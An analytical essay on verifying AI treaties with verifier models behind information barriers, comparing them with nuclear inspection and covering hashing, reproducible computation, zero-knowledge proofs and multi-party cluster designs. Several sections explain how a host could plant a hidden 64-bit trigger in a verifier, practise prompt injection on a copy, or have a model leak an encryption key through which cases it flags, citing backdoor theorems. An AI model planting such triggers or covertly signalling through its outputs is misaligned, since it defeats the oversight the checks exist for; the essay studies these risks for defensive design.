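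In another proposal by Scher and Thiergart, one country writes a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and the other country, the host, must run it on its users' conversations. The classifier outputs only "permitted" or "not permitted". Scher and Thiergart want to hide how it works from the host, which could otherwise find ways around it. Nuclear designers ruled out such black boxes, but a host with a copy of the classifier could try thousands of disguises in private and use one that passes.

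Baker and colleagues compare three ways to examine the evidence. Designers of fixed tests must foresee what the tests will encounter. Human auditors can design new tests as they learn more, but they have to see some of the secret evidence. AI auditors could adapt in the same way, and the parties could wipe their memory afterwards. In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI systems would be capable and reliable enough. Systems have improved a good deal since, but a rival cannot tell from a system's greater capability whether it contains a hidden rule.

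An AI auditor might work in a sealed room at the host's data centre. The inspector would pick a few conversations at random from a record of the traffic, and the host would send them into the room with anything else needed for the examination, even the model weights. The auditor could analyse this material in any way the inspector liked. Only a verdict would leave the room, and the host would read it before the inspector did.

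Such verdicts could still carry a hidden message, as in the nuclear case, but limiting the output protects the weights much better than it protects ideas. Ten thousand yes-or-no verdicts a day could carry at most 1,250 bytes. At that rate, stealing a billion parameters of one byte each would take about 2,200 years. But 1,250 bytes is about 200 words of English, enough to describe a valuable training method.

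### Could the agreement stick to measurable quantities?

The simplest objection to a neural verifier is that negotiators could avoid questions that need one. Earlier arms control agreements did this by counting missiles instead of warheads.

Scher and Thiergart work through a rule of this kind. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of 128 and restrict the connections between groups. A group that answers users' questions needs to receive only text, at about 85 kilobytes per second. Groups that train a model together also have to share updates to its parameters. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, sharing these updates takes about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, roughly 1.5 million times as much. An inspector could use special network equipment, cameras and occasional visits to check that traffic stays below a limit set between these two rates, without seeing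 any code or data.

Newer training methods share updates less often and compress them, which Scher and Thiergart estimate could cut the traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes per second. Their suggested limit of 125 kilobytes per second would still make such training about a hundred times slower, but it does not account for future methods. Measurable limits like this one would need regular revision.

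Caps on computation are only a stand-in for what governments care about. A cap applies equally to a medical model and a weapons model of the same size. Scher and Thiergart say they focus on caps partly because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to work with a better goal. Broader bans can make judgement easier, but they do not remove the need for it. Scher and Thiergart note that a ban on all conversations about cybersecurity would be easier to enforce than a ban on helping with attacks, but it would also stop people from getting help with defence.

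I expect a first agreement to rely mainly on measurable limits, because the inspector can check them with fairly simple equipment and no verifier model. There is a case for a neural verifier only if governments also want rules about content or purpose.

### Could people do the reading?

The host could admit human examiners for those rules. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating auditors who volunteer for the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. They also suggest a multinational committee to examine conversations that a classifier has flagged.

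The usual reason is that there is too much text for people to read. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a group of 128 chips can take in about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or roughly 30,000 words. A person reads about four words per second, so keeping up with one group would take 7,500 people reading around the clock.

However, examiners can read a random sample instead of everything. If they read 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no violations, they can be 95 percent confident that violations make up less than 1 percent of the total. (At a true share of 1 percent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.) A small team could do this every day. Scher and Thiergart expect that serious misuse would usually take many queries, which makes sampling more useful. But ruling out violations as rare as one in a million with the same confidence would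 require reading about three million conversations. Volume is therefore a strong reason to use a machine only when rare items matter, such as a few documents in a huge training set that teach weapons design.

Secrecy is the better argument for putting a neural network inside the barrier. Nobody can memorise a billion parameters, but an examiner who understands the host's code well enough to spot a disguised training run may also understand what makes the host's training methods good. Harack writes that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas designers can prevent code from storing or sending anything unnecessary. He adds that both parties can inspect code down to the last byte and prove it correct for its purpose.

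A verifier model has only part of this advantage. The parties can erase its memory, but they cannot read its weights as they would read code. The inspector can trust human examiners fairly easily because it chooses them, but the host finds them hard to accept because it cannot erase what they learn. A verifier model is easier for the host to accept than human examiners, but harder for the inspector to trust.

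### Has anyone built one?

No one appears to have built a verifier model for use between rival states, or tested one between them. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies in their paper, which covers much more than AI auditors, still need to be built or stress-tested. Scher and Thiergart describe many of their mechanisms as still just ideas. In 2024 they estimated that AI systems able to work on secret data and release only a harmless result were one to four years away.

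Duddu and He (2026) describe the closest thing to a working example, a prototype, in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. It runs language models inside a protected area of a chip, which keeps other software on the machine from reading the data. The chip also signs a statement of which program it ran. They chose this approach partly because cryptographic methods for running such models privately can take hundreds of seconds per token. The prototype answers questions about private documents and compares private lists, and a second component checks each answer for leaks.

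Duddu and He tested it against people who try to extract secrets through cleverly worded questions. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the work does not cover attacks that measure things like timing or power use. Companies that share a supplier may accept those conditions, but a state that suspects its rival of tampering with the chips could not.

According to Harack, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have also demonstrated how several organisations could inspect a piece of code together, then run it on data they kept private from one another. The participants were cooperating, and the demonstration relied on code they could inspect. Harack thinks the approach could already work at scale for commercial models, but warns against betting that current hardware protections would withstand a determined attempt by the United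 States or China to break them.

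## Which inspection steps still work on a billion-parameter model?

The demonstration Harack describes used code that every participant could inspect. A verifier model would replace much of that code with a file of numbers. Nuclear inspectors have several ways to examine a device they did not build, some of which become much easier on a model file while others stop working.

| Inspection step | Nuclear barrier | Verifier model |
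|---|---|---|
| Confirm that it is the agreed item | Compare photographs and x-rays with a reference copy | Compare hashes, which differ if any bit differs |
| Take a copy apart | Build spares and sacrifice some | Copy the file at almost no cost |
| Inspect it again after use | The part that held secrets is off limits | The weights are unchanged, but the machine's memory is off limits |
| Read the design | A few thousand bytes of code | Every number is visible, but the rule is not |
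| Test it on known samples | Few tests, with scarce nuclear material | Millions of tests, which can still miss a hidden rule |

### Is it the agreed file?

Checking hardware is slow. Tolk describes inspectors using x-rays and microscopes to compare parts with a "golden copy", a reference unit bought through a trusted channel. In *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, Kouzes and Fuller (2001) recommend photographing the circuit boards, which they consider more effective than comparing them by eye. A photograph won't show a change inside a chip.

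An inspector can check a model file with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, including the 16 billion bits of a model with a billion 16-bit parameters. Each party computes the hash of the file it approved, and an ordinary computer can check another copy against that hash in seconds. The parties need a current hash function, because researchers have made pairs of different files with the same hash under older ones, such as MD5.

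Comparing hashes reveals even a harmless change to a model. Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* describes compressed versions of its Gemma 3 language models that store each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the 27-billion-parameter model from 54 GB to 14.1 GB. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but it has a different hash and might give a different verdict in a close case, so the parties have to agree on one exact file.

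A hash can reveal changes only in the files it covers. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a radiation detector that alters a standard software library loaded by the analysis program. A hash of the program's own source file would still match. The altered library makes the system count a random 10 percent of gamma rays twice during the hour of a planned inspection, so a host could remove 10 percent of the nuclear material from a weapon and still get roughly the expected count.

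A verifier model has similar weak points. Suppose it scores each case from 0 to 1 for how likely a violation is, and the device shows "not compliant" above a threshold of 0.5 stored in a settings file. A host who changes the threshold to 0.99 lets nearly everything through without changing the weights. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source software security group, addresses part of this problem by listing the hash of every file in a bundle and signing the whole list. The bundle can include the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. The inspector would also want the list to cover the program that runs the model and the exact instructions the model receives.

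Someone also has to compute the hash on the machine that produces the verdicts. A rigged machine could report the right hash while running a different model, so the result is reliable only if the hardware is trustworthy.

### Copies to take apart

Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool for authentication, but it uses up spare hardware modules. An inspector can take home a perfect copy of a model file and test it in any way, such as recording every intermediate number behind a verdict or deleting parameters to see what changes, then start again from a fresh copy. The host can do the same, so neither party has to insist on being the last to inspect the file in private.

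However, random selection no longer deters cheating when the verifier is a model. It works on hardware because the inspector may take apart a rigged device. To rig a model, the host would plant a hidden rule, meaning behaviour that appears only on inputs its author knows, before the parties agreed on the file. Every copy would then contain the rule, and every hash would match. The inspector would be certain to take home a rigged copy but might not recognise it as one.

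A dishonest host can also use a perfect copy of the model to practise an attack. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* presents a prototype in which an openly available language model answers agreed questions about two parties' private data. Each party can probe an identical copy on its own computers for as long as it likes. The post warns that one of them could use this to perfect a prompt injection, which is text in the data that gives the model new instructions. A host could do this even if the model contained no hidden rule.

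### Inspection after use

In the British and Norwegian barrier, one module handled the host's secrets and ran the decision rule, so the inspector lost access to both after a measurement. A verifier model can store its decision rule separately from the host's secrets, because training sets the weights and running the model only reads them. If the weights have the same hash before and after the inspection, the weights file contains no trace of the host's data. The parties would have to rule out any feature that lets the model learn or store information during the inspection.

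The secrets are in the machine's memory. As a language model processes a text, it usually stores numbers computed from each token to avoid computing them again. Someone who copied those numbers could probably recover much of the text. The machine may also write logs, temporary files and error reports. MacArthur and colleagues require that a barrier hold nothing sensitive once the power is off. For a verifier, this means keeping the weights in read-only storage, using working memory that empties without power, and writing no logs.

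Some designs keep logs on purpose. *Auditor in a box* proposes one use in which an AI company would store encrypted customer conversations that only the sealed machine could read. The model could then look for misuse spread over many messages. The post concedes that poor security could still expose the logs.

An inspector can also check a model's output after use by repeating the calculation, because a program with the same weights and input can give exactly the same answer. This doesn't work for warheads, because gamma-ray counts vary from one measurement to the next. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes auditing data centres this way. The inspector picks a past output, and computers in a secure room repeat the calculation and compare the hash of the result with the original hash. The parties could check a disputed verdict in the same way, provided the host has kept the input.

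Exact repetition takes some care. Computers round their sums, so the result can depend on the order of addition, and chips that add many numbers at once may use a different order each time. Rounded to three digits at every step, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 101 if the chip adds the two small numbers first. This difference could change the verdict when the score is close to the limit, so the parties would have to keep the order of addition the same in every run.

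If rerunning the agreed model on the same input gives the same output, this shows that the machine ran that model on that input. If the agreed model contains a hidden rule that causes a false verdict, the rerun will reproduce that verdict.

### Why reading the weights fails

A model with a billion two-byte parameters takes up 2 GB, the same size Google gives for its one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is about 500,000 times the size of the program for Kütt and Glaser's Apple IIe barrier, which fits into about 4,000 bytes. A person reading one instruction per second could finish the Apple program in a little over half an hour, while reading the model at one parameter per second would take about 32 years without a break.

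The main obstacle to inspecting parameters one by one is that a single parameter, say −0.0137, rarely means anything by itself, so inspectors would have nothing to report. Size is a lesser obstacle, because a thousand people could share the work and finish in twelve days.

In the Apple program, a suspicious instruction can stand out. If the program checked the date, a reader would ask why a gamma-ray counter needed it. Engineers wrote each instruction for a purpose, which the documents should state. But nobody chose the weight value −0.0137, so even an honest developer could not say what it is for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, contrasts code that engineers can debug with trained weights, whose deeper workings it describes as "effectively opaque to human observers".

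Nuclear inspectors also need to confirm that the source code they read produced the program that runs. Kouzes and Fuller ask the inspector to rebuild the program from its source code with the original compiler and show that the result matches what is installed. Without this check, they say, reading the source gives no assurance. The closest equivalent for a model is to repeat an agreed training process and check that it produces the same weights. A match is evidence of where the weights came from, but not of what they compute.

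Confirming a model's identity does not show how it will behave. Google's security team (2025) described models as "an uninspectable collection of weights" and introduced signatures that show whether anyone has altered them, but these work equally well on a good model and a rigged one. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that even if the parties could keep tests of a model's abilities secure and be sure they had the right model, many important properties might remain impossible to verify because the science of evaluation is still young.

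Researchers are trying to translate weights into concepts that people understand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that these methods do not yet provide evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive. Rival governments would probably be harder to convince than experts.

Kouzes and Fuller describe a scale of confidence in nuclear monitoring equipment, from level 0, where the inspector can have none, to level 4. Level 1 is the minimum for any monitoring equipment and requires evidence that it works as its documents describe. At level 2, the inspector also analyses the detailed design of each module. A model's developers can document its layout, but the layout doesn't explain how the model reaches a verdict. A verifier model would therefore probably stop at level 1, below the level 3 that Kouzes and Fuller prefer for monitoring equipment.

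### What a million tests can show

An inspector who cannot read the rule can still test it. Nuclear inspectors do this with radioactive samples whose contents they know. MacArthur and colleagues explain that this is awkward on site because realistic samples contain kilograms of nuclear material, and it is hard to see how anyone could place one in the device without the host knowing which sample it was.

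Testing a model is much easier because the inspector can run the tests at home, in secret, and the test cases are only files. Someone has to know the right answer to each test case. For example, the inspector could collect genuine weather and training programs, then disguise some of the training programs as weather simulations.

If the model gets a million of these cases right with no errors, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 in a million. The arithmetic is the same as for a sample of 300 conversations, and *If you can't trust then verify* gives the general rule that after n random checks with no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

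A real model would probably give some wrong verdicts. If it gave 1,000 in a million tests, the inspector would know that its error rate was close to 0.1 percent. For ordinary mistakes, this is better evidence than the 150 measurements of each item on the Apple IIe.

These figures apply only to cases like those tested. The host's real data are secret, so the inspector has to guess what they look like. A host who wants to cheat will look for cases the inspector did not think of.

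A hidden rule is much harder to find. Suppose the model shows "compliant" whenever the host's code contains one particular 64-bit number. Programs often contain arbitrary numbers of this size, such as the seed that starts a random-number generator, so the number would look innocent. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values. If each of the million tests contained a different random value, the chance that one of them would trigger the rule is

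1,000,000 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁴

or about 5 in 100 trillion. Trying every value at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. The model could therefore have an excellent test record and still pass any violation the host chose.

A hidden switch in a nuclear device escapes testing in the same way, but Kouzes and Fuller want the barrier's shielding to keep remote control signals out, which makes a switch harder to use. Shielding would not help with a verifier model, because the trigger can arrive inside the data the verifier has to read. The host also has little room to put an exact signal in a gamma-ray spectrum, since the counts are few and vary at random, but it controls every bit in a set of code and documents, which may contain billions of them.

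Using the verifier would not necessarily expose the rule either. *Auditor in a box* proposes an appeals process in which a wrongly flagged host supplies more evidence for the model to review. But a host has no reason to appeal when the model wrongly passes it, so the parties might correct many ordinary errors and never discover the deliberate ones.

### How much can the verdicts leak?

The model's size hardly matters when the host checks whether the device could give away secrets. *Auditor in a box* suggests placing a small fixed program between the model and the outside world. This program releases a single bit per run, "no matter what happens inside". The host can read the program in full, even if nobody can read the model.

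Each yes-or-no verdict can reveal at most one bit, so 1,000 verdicts can reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. This limit would hold even if the inspector had trained the model solely to steal secrets.

The limit on how much information the device can leak holds only if the verdicts are the only thing that gets out. A language model takes longer to read a long document than a short one, so the device has to show every verdict after the same fixed time to avoid revealing the document's length. An error message would count as a third possible result, which would raise the most that a thousand results can carry from 1,000 bits to about 1,585. The device should therefore show "not compliant" when something goes wrong, or the host should allow for the extra bits. The host also has to check for radio signals, sound and other emissions, as it would with a nuclear barrier.

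A thousand bits is very little compared with the host's data, but it is enough to hold a typical 256-bit encryption key. With a stolen key, the inspector could decrypt any amount of data already copied in encrypted form. The host should therefore keep keys and passwords out of anything the verifier reads.

If a dishonest model encoded a key directly in its verdicts, with "compliant" for 0 and "not compliant" for 1, it would flag about half of all cases, and the host would notice. It could instead encode the key in which cases it flagged. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten cases out of 1,000, so ten false alarms could carry about 78 bits. About 45 false alarms would be enough for a 256-bit key. The model keeps no memory between cases, so it would have to find the key in each case and have some way to tell the cases apart.

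The parties can lower the limit by releasing less. If the device reports only how many of the 1,000 cases failed, there are 1,001 possible results, which carry about 10 bits. A single verdict for the whole batch carries one bit. But with either report, the inspector would not know which cases to investigate, and with a single verdict, one false alarm would fail the entire batch.

Small additions can raise the limit again. *Auditor in a box* proposes discouraging hosts from abusing appeals by keeping a public record, in which the model summarises each successful appeal in a few words. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 4,096 could carry 60 bits, as much as 60 one-bit verdicts. It would be safer to have the model choose from a short, fixed list of reasons.

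The limit of one bit per verdict restricts the amount of information released, whatever its value, so it does little to protect a host with a very valuable yes-or-no secret. A reader's comment on *Auditor in a box* describes a model that secretly checks whether a company uses a certain training technique and raises a false alarm if it does. The company might win its appeal, but the inspector would already know that it uses the technique.

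The host can get most of its assurance from parts that stay small, such as the program that releases the verdict and the clock that delays it. The inspector needs assurance that the verdict is true, which depends on the weights. The model's opacity therefore harms the inspector's authentication more than the host's certification. In a reciprocal agreement, however, each state would also act as inspector and face the harder problem of authentication.

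## Can each side bring its own chips and its own model instead?

A matching hash means little if the machine that reports it is rigged. Nuclear designers tried to address this problem by making the hardware simple enough for both parties to inspect. A verifier model needs far more computing power than such simple hardware can supply.

### Why simple hardware is too slow

For each token, a language model typically uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a billion-parameter model needs about a billion of these steps. The 6502 chip in the Apple IIe barrier has no multiply instruction and has to build each product from smaller operations. If each step takes 100 clock cycles (an assumption) and the chip runs through a million cycles per second, one token takes

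1,000,000,000 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. A page of 500 words would take about two years.

A chip that ran at a gigahertz and completed one step per cycle would need a second per token, or about eleven minutes per page. That might be fast enough for a small sample of documents, but such a chip is no longer easy to inspect. According to Kütt and Glaser, today's processors have billions of transistors. Even one billion is about 236,000 times as many as the 4,237 in the 6502.

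Photographing every transistor might not be enough either. Researchers have already demonstrated an attack that changes only the impurities that control how a transistor conducts. It adds no circuitry and leaves the layout alone, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make an AI chip that two rival states can both trust.

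### Splitting one device between the parties

Some nuclear designers have also moved away from a device that both parties trust in full. Sandia's Modular ReProgrammable Information Barrier uses an FPGA to process its measurements. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023) explain in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* that an FPGA is flexible enough for the job but lacks many of the spare functions in a microprocessor that an attacker could exploit. The parties could also reprogram the same hardware for different sensors without working out new inspection procedures for each one.

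The device has a "red side", which handles the secret data, and a "black side", which receives only the harmless result and displays it. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes the 2024 version, in which the host supplies the red hardware and so knows that it contains no hidden transmitter. The program that runs on it comes from the inspector, who therefore knows that the program contains no hidden switch. Each party also brings its own black side, so neither has to read the result from the other's display.

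The inspector's program still runs on the host's chip, however, which could be rigged to change the result. An FPGA makes this harder if the host has to build the chip before it knows which circuit the inspector will load. But the host will probably want to read the program in advance to check what information it releases, which would give it time to prepare. If the same arrangement ran a verifier model, the inspector would supply the weights, but the host's chip would still do all the calculations behind the verdict.

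### Three machines that check each other

Cankaya's system avoids this by giving each party a complete machine. It works as follows:

1. Devices on the data centre's network links compute hashes of the traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the traffic.
2. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random. The host must feed the matching data into a sealed evaluation environment inside its own data centre. If the data is missing or has a different hash, the host fails the check.
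3. At least three small clusters of computers receive the same data. The host trusts one cluster, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The clusters have different hardware, software and supply chains.
4. Each cluster repeats the computation that the host says it ran, and then judges whether it broke the rules.
5. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, both parties see the result. If they disagree, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins.

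The hashes stop the host from altering its records after it learns which ones the inspector wants to see. To produce a false "compliant" result, the host would have to corrupt both its own cluster and the inspector's, in a room that both parties guard. An inspector trying to steal data would have to get it past the host's comparison. The host also relays every outgoing message through its own equipment, which removes any signal hidden in the message's timing or in the light that carries it. The inspector's cluster receives a copy of the relayed message, so it can detect any changes the host made.

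The inspector's cluster can still leak one bit through a deliberate fault that forces a disagreement, because the missing result is a signal. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

An inspector may not have a fast AI chip that it trusts. Cankaya suggests having a small trusted computer control a fast, untrusted one. The small computer passes on the inputs of the host's calculation but withholds the output that the host claims. The fast chip cannot copy an output it has not received, so it must do the calculation to produce a match. This works well for repeating a long calculation, but much less well for a verdict, which has only two possible values. A chip rigged by the host could answer "compliant" without doing the calculation. The inspector could mix in known violations to catch a chip that always answers "compliant", but a chip that does so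 only when the input contains a trigger would pass the test.

The scheme also fails if the clusters share a weakness. Cankaya wants them to share as little hardware design and code as possible. That may be hard for a large verifier, because few companies make chips fast enough to run one.

The parties still have to inspect some parts together, but these parts contain no computers. They are mainly

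- fibre splitters, which copy a signal so that both parties receive it
- data diodes, which let a signal travel in only one direction
- the enclosures that stop signals from bypassing the monitored links.

The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Either party could also remove a part without warning and take it to a laboratory. Checking the splitter is much easier than authenticating a processor, though the parties would also have to check the cabling and control who enters the room. Cankaya has not settled how to supply the room with power safely, or whose device should feed in the data before the splitter copies it.

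The system is still a draft, which Cankaya published to invite criticism. Some of its parts have precedents. One research group built a prototype circuit that checks a larger processor's work before releasing any output, and the circuit's design took only 3,543 lines of code. Nobody appears to have tested the full system against an opponent.

Even with perfect hardware, three clusters running the same rigged model would return the same false verdict, so the parties would still need a model that both trust.

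### Getting the same answer twice

The clusters can check each other only if honest machines give the same answer. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. That order differs between types of chip, and it can change on a single chip depending on how many requests the chip handles at once. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that if a rounding difference changes one token of a model's output, every later token can change too, because the model generates each token from the ones before it.

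Such small differences usually won't change a yes-or-no verdict. But suppose, to use an invented figure, that one case in 10,000 scores so close to the limit that rounding can change the verdict. A facility that judged 10,000 cases a day would then have about one false disagreement a day, and each one would start an investigation.

One solution is to record the order of the sums and reproduce it. According to Cankaya, the host has to declare the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these, a single number, changes while the model is running. A different type of computer can then reproduce the original chip's arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters. The method places little burden on the host, which only has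 to avoid calculations whose order varies by chance. Most of the extra work falls on whoever repeats the calculation. The demonstration software is not optimised, and Cankaya does not settle how much slower than the original the repeat can acceptably be.

Verde, a 2025 system, instead makes every machine add in the same order and has produced identical results on several types of Nvidia chip. It uses 32-bit numbers, which AI chips generally process more slowly than the shorter formats that companies prefer.

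Other researchers accept small differences and test whether they are too large to be caused by rounding. *TOPLOC*, also from 2025, takes a compact fingerprint of a model's intermediate numbers. In the paper's own tests, it caught every change to the model, the prompt or the precision, and raised no false alarms across several types of chip. The fingerprint is therefore good evidence of which model ran. But any tolerance leaves some freedom in the numbers, and Cankaya worries that a host could use it to carry hidden information.

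Integers remove the rounding problem because whole numbers give the same total in any order. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to run entirely on integers. The converted model's first choice of token matched the original's in 86.3 percent of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 percent higher. Solberg also tested two newer models on general knowledge and school mathematics, and their integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

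The loss of accuracy matters to a company that already sells the original model. The main objection to integer versions in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is that they are not what the company actually runs. Two states building a verifier could avoid this objection by adopting the integer version from the start and running all their tests on it. They could also keep the software unchanged and process one case at a time. The verifier's outputs should therefore be easier to reproduce exactly than those of the commercial models it checks.

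### Proving the output instead

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the extra machines. The proof shows that an agreed calculation gave a stated result, without revealing the secret inputs. The host would run the verifier model on its own chips and publish the verdict with a proof. The inspector would check the proof on its own computer and would not have to trust the host's hardware.

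Until recently this was too slow to be practical. One earlier system needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *DiFR* (2025). The table shows four other systems. The DeepProve figure comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the zkLLM figure from Cankaya, and the others from Solberg, who built Sable.

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
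| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 | 526 s | 32 CPU threads |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 s | One A100 GPU |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion used per token | 1,024 | About 9 s on average, in batches of 24 | One H100 GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | 92.5 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the hardware differs and the systems prove different things. Proving is still much slower than running the model. Solberg gives a slowdown factor of 41 to 50 for Sable, and Song says FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text. But Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs only 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. If proving time fell in proportion to the number of parameters, a billion-parameter verifier would need about three seconds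 to prove its verdict on a 3,000-word document. Overheads would probably make it somewhat slower, but the time and expense of proving no longer look like the main obstacle.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. Solberg designed Sable for a customer who knows the prompt and wants to check which model answered it, whereas an information barrier must keep the document secret when both parties know the model. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge and reveal some information about the numbers inside the calculation. FlashProve's proofs hide the model's weights, but a barrier would also have to hide the input and show that it matched the hash recorded earlier. Otherwise, the host could substitute a harmless document and provide a valid proof of the model's verdict on that document.

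Length is another limit. FlashProve's published tests used 1,024 tokens at a time, or under 800 words, and Sable's used up to 16,384, or about 12,000 words. The code and data for one large training run would be far longer, so the parties would have to split the evidence and find a way to combine the verdicts.

Checking only part of the calculation is much faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for zkLLM to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method records the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small part of it for checking. But the revealed part contains intermediate numbers, which could disclose something about a secret document.

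Song also checks random parts, but keeps them hidden. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the work and still pass every time. Song accepts this because a company that cheats to save money usually has to skip a lot of work. A treaty violator has a different motive and would willingly run the whole calculation if it could change one word at the end. Song explicitly leaves out small changes to the output, and changing a verdict would be a small change. A barrier would therefore need a proof of every step.

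Even a full proof would not expose a hidden rule, because the host could honestly prove that the agreed model had answered "compliant".

### One verifier each

The parties could use separate models as well as separate machines. Each would train its own verifier in private and bring it to the sealed room, where both verifiers would read the same evidence and the device would show both verdicts. The inspector would no longer depend on a model that the host had helped to make. The host could not practise against the inspector's verifier, because it would never have a copy, but it could still limit that verifier's leaks to one bit per verdict.

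If each side brings its own model, it is hard to know what to do when the verdicts differ, because two different models can disagree while both work as their makers intended. When two machines run the same model and disagree, at least one has gone wrong, and engineers can repeat the calculation to find out which.

Suppose that the verifiers examine 500 cases, all of them compliant. Each verifier wrongly flags 2 percent, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that exactly one of them flags a given case is

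2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392

so the parties should expect about 20 disputes. The average results would be as follows:

| | Host's verifier: compliant | Host's verifier: not compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's verifier: compliant | 480.2 | 9.8 |
| Inspector's verifier: not compliant | 9.8 | 0.2 |

Now suppose the host adds five real violations and rigs its own verifier to pass them. If the inspector's verifier catches 90 percent of violations, it will flag 4.5 of these five on average. Including false alarms, there will be about 14 cases that only the inspector's verifier flags. Roughly a third of those flags are correct, but the host can say they are all mistakes, and the inspector has no evidence to show which are correct.

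A fixed rule for combining the two verdicts does not help much, because it effectively lets one party's model decide. If one flag is enough for a violation, the inspector can train its verifier to raise false flags. If both verifiers have to flag a case, the host can rig its own not to flag the host's violations.

The mistakes may not be independent either, especially if both parties train their verifiers on similar public text. In the extreme case, both verifiers would wrongly flag the same 10 of the 500 compliant cases. There would be no disputes, but the host would face ten false accusations that matched its own verifier's output.

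A third verifier could break ties. If it also had a 2 percent false alarm rate, independent of the other two, a majority would wrongly flag only about 0.6 of the 500 cases. But the rivals would have to find a third party that they both trust and that can train a capable model, and each would suspect the other of having influenced it.

People could examine the disputed cases instead, but they would then see some of the secrets that the barrier is meant to protect. Better verifiers would produce fewer disputes. At 10,000 cases a day, there would be about 390 disputes a day if each verifier had a false alarm rate of 2 percent, and about 20 if the rate were 0.1 percent. The parties would still need to agree in advance on how to investigate a dispute and when to end the investigation. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the inspector treats every technical fault as cheating, but that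 deterrence weakens if a host can dismiss every anomaly as a fault. Paired verifiers would make this problem worse, because most of their disputes could arise from the two models classifying a case differently, with no cheating or fault to find.

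## Can inspection rule out a hidden rule in the weights?

If the inspector could show that a shared verifier model contained no hidden rule, the parties would not need two verifiers or a way to settle disputes between them. Random tests have almost no chance of hitting a 64-bit trigger, but an inspector who has the model file can also study the weights. In 2022 four computer scientists proved that, for some kinds of model, even studying the weights is not enough to rule out a hidden rule.

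### What the theorems say

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as in the last digits of the loan amount. A host that had helped to train a verifier could make similar changes to its own evidence so that the verifier accepts it.

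An examiner receives one model and has to decide whether it is rigged or was produced by the agreed training method. The hidden rule is undetectable if no efficient examiner can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. "Efficient" means the examiner's work grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger, so an examiner with unlimited computing power might still detect the rule.

The theorems cover two kinds of examiner. A black-box examiner can run the model on any inputs but cannot look inside it. A white-box examiner also has every weight and all the training data.

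| Examiner | Models covered | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | Reversing a one-way function |
| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer, trained with random Fourier features | Finding short vectors in a lattice |
| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Finding a planted clique |

The random Fourier features method sets a network's first layer at random and trains only the output layer. A ReLU unit passes on its total input only if that total is positive.

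A one-way function is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and digital signatures depend on such functions. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and in hundreds of dimensions the shortest steps between them are extremely hard to find. A planted clique is a group of people who all know one another, hidden in a large random network of acquaintances.

Cryptographers have good reason to think these problems are hard, though nobody has proved it. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on lattice problems, so an inspector with a reliable test for the lattice-based rule could use that test to break such encryption.

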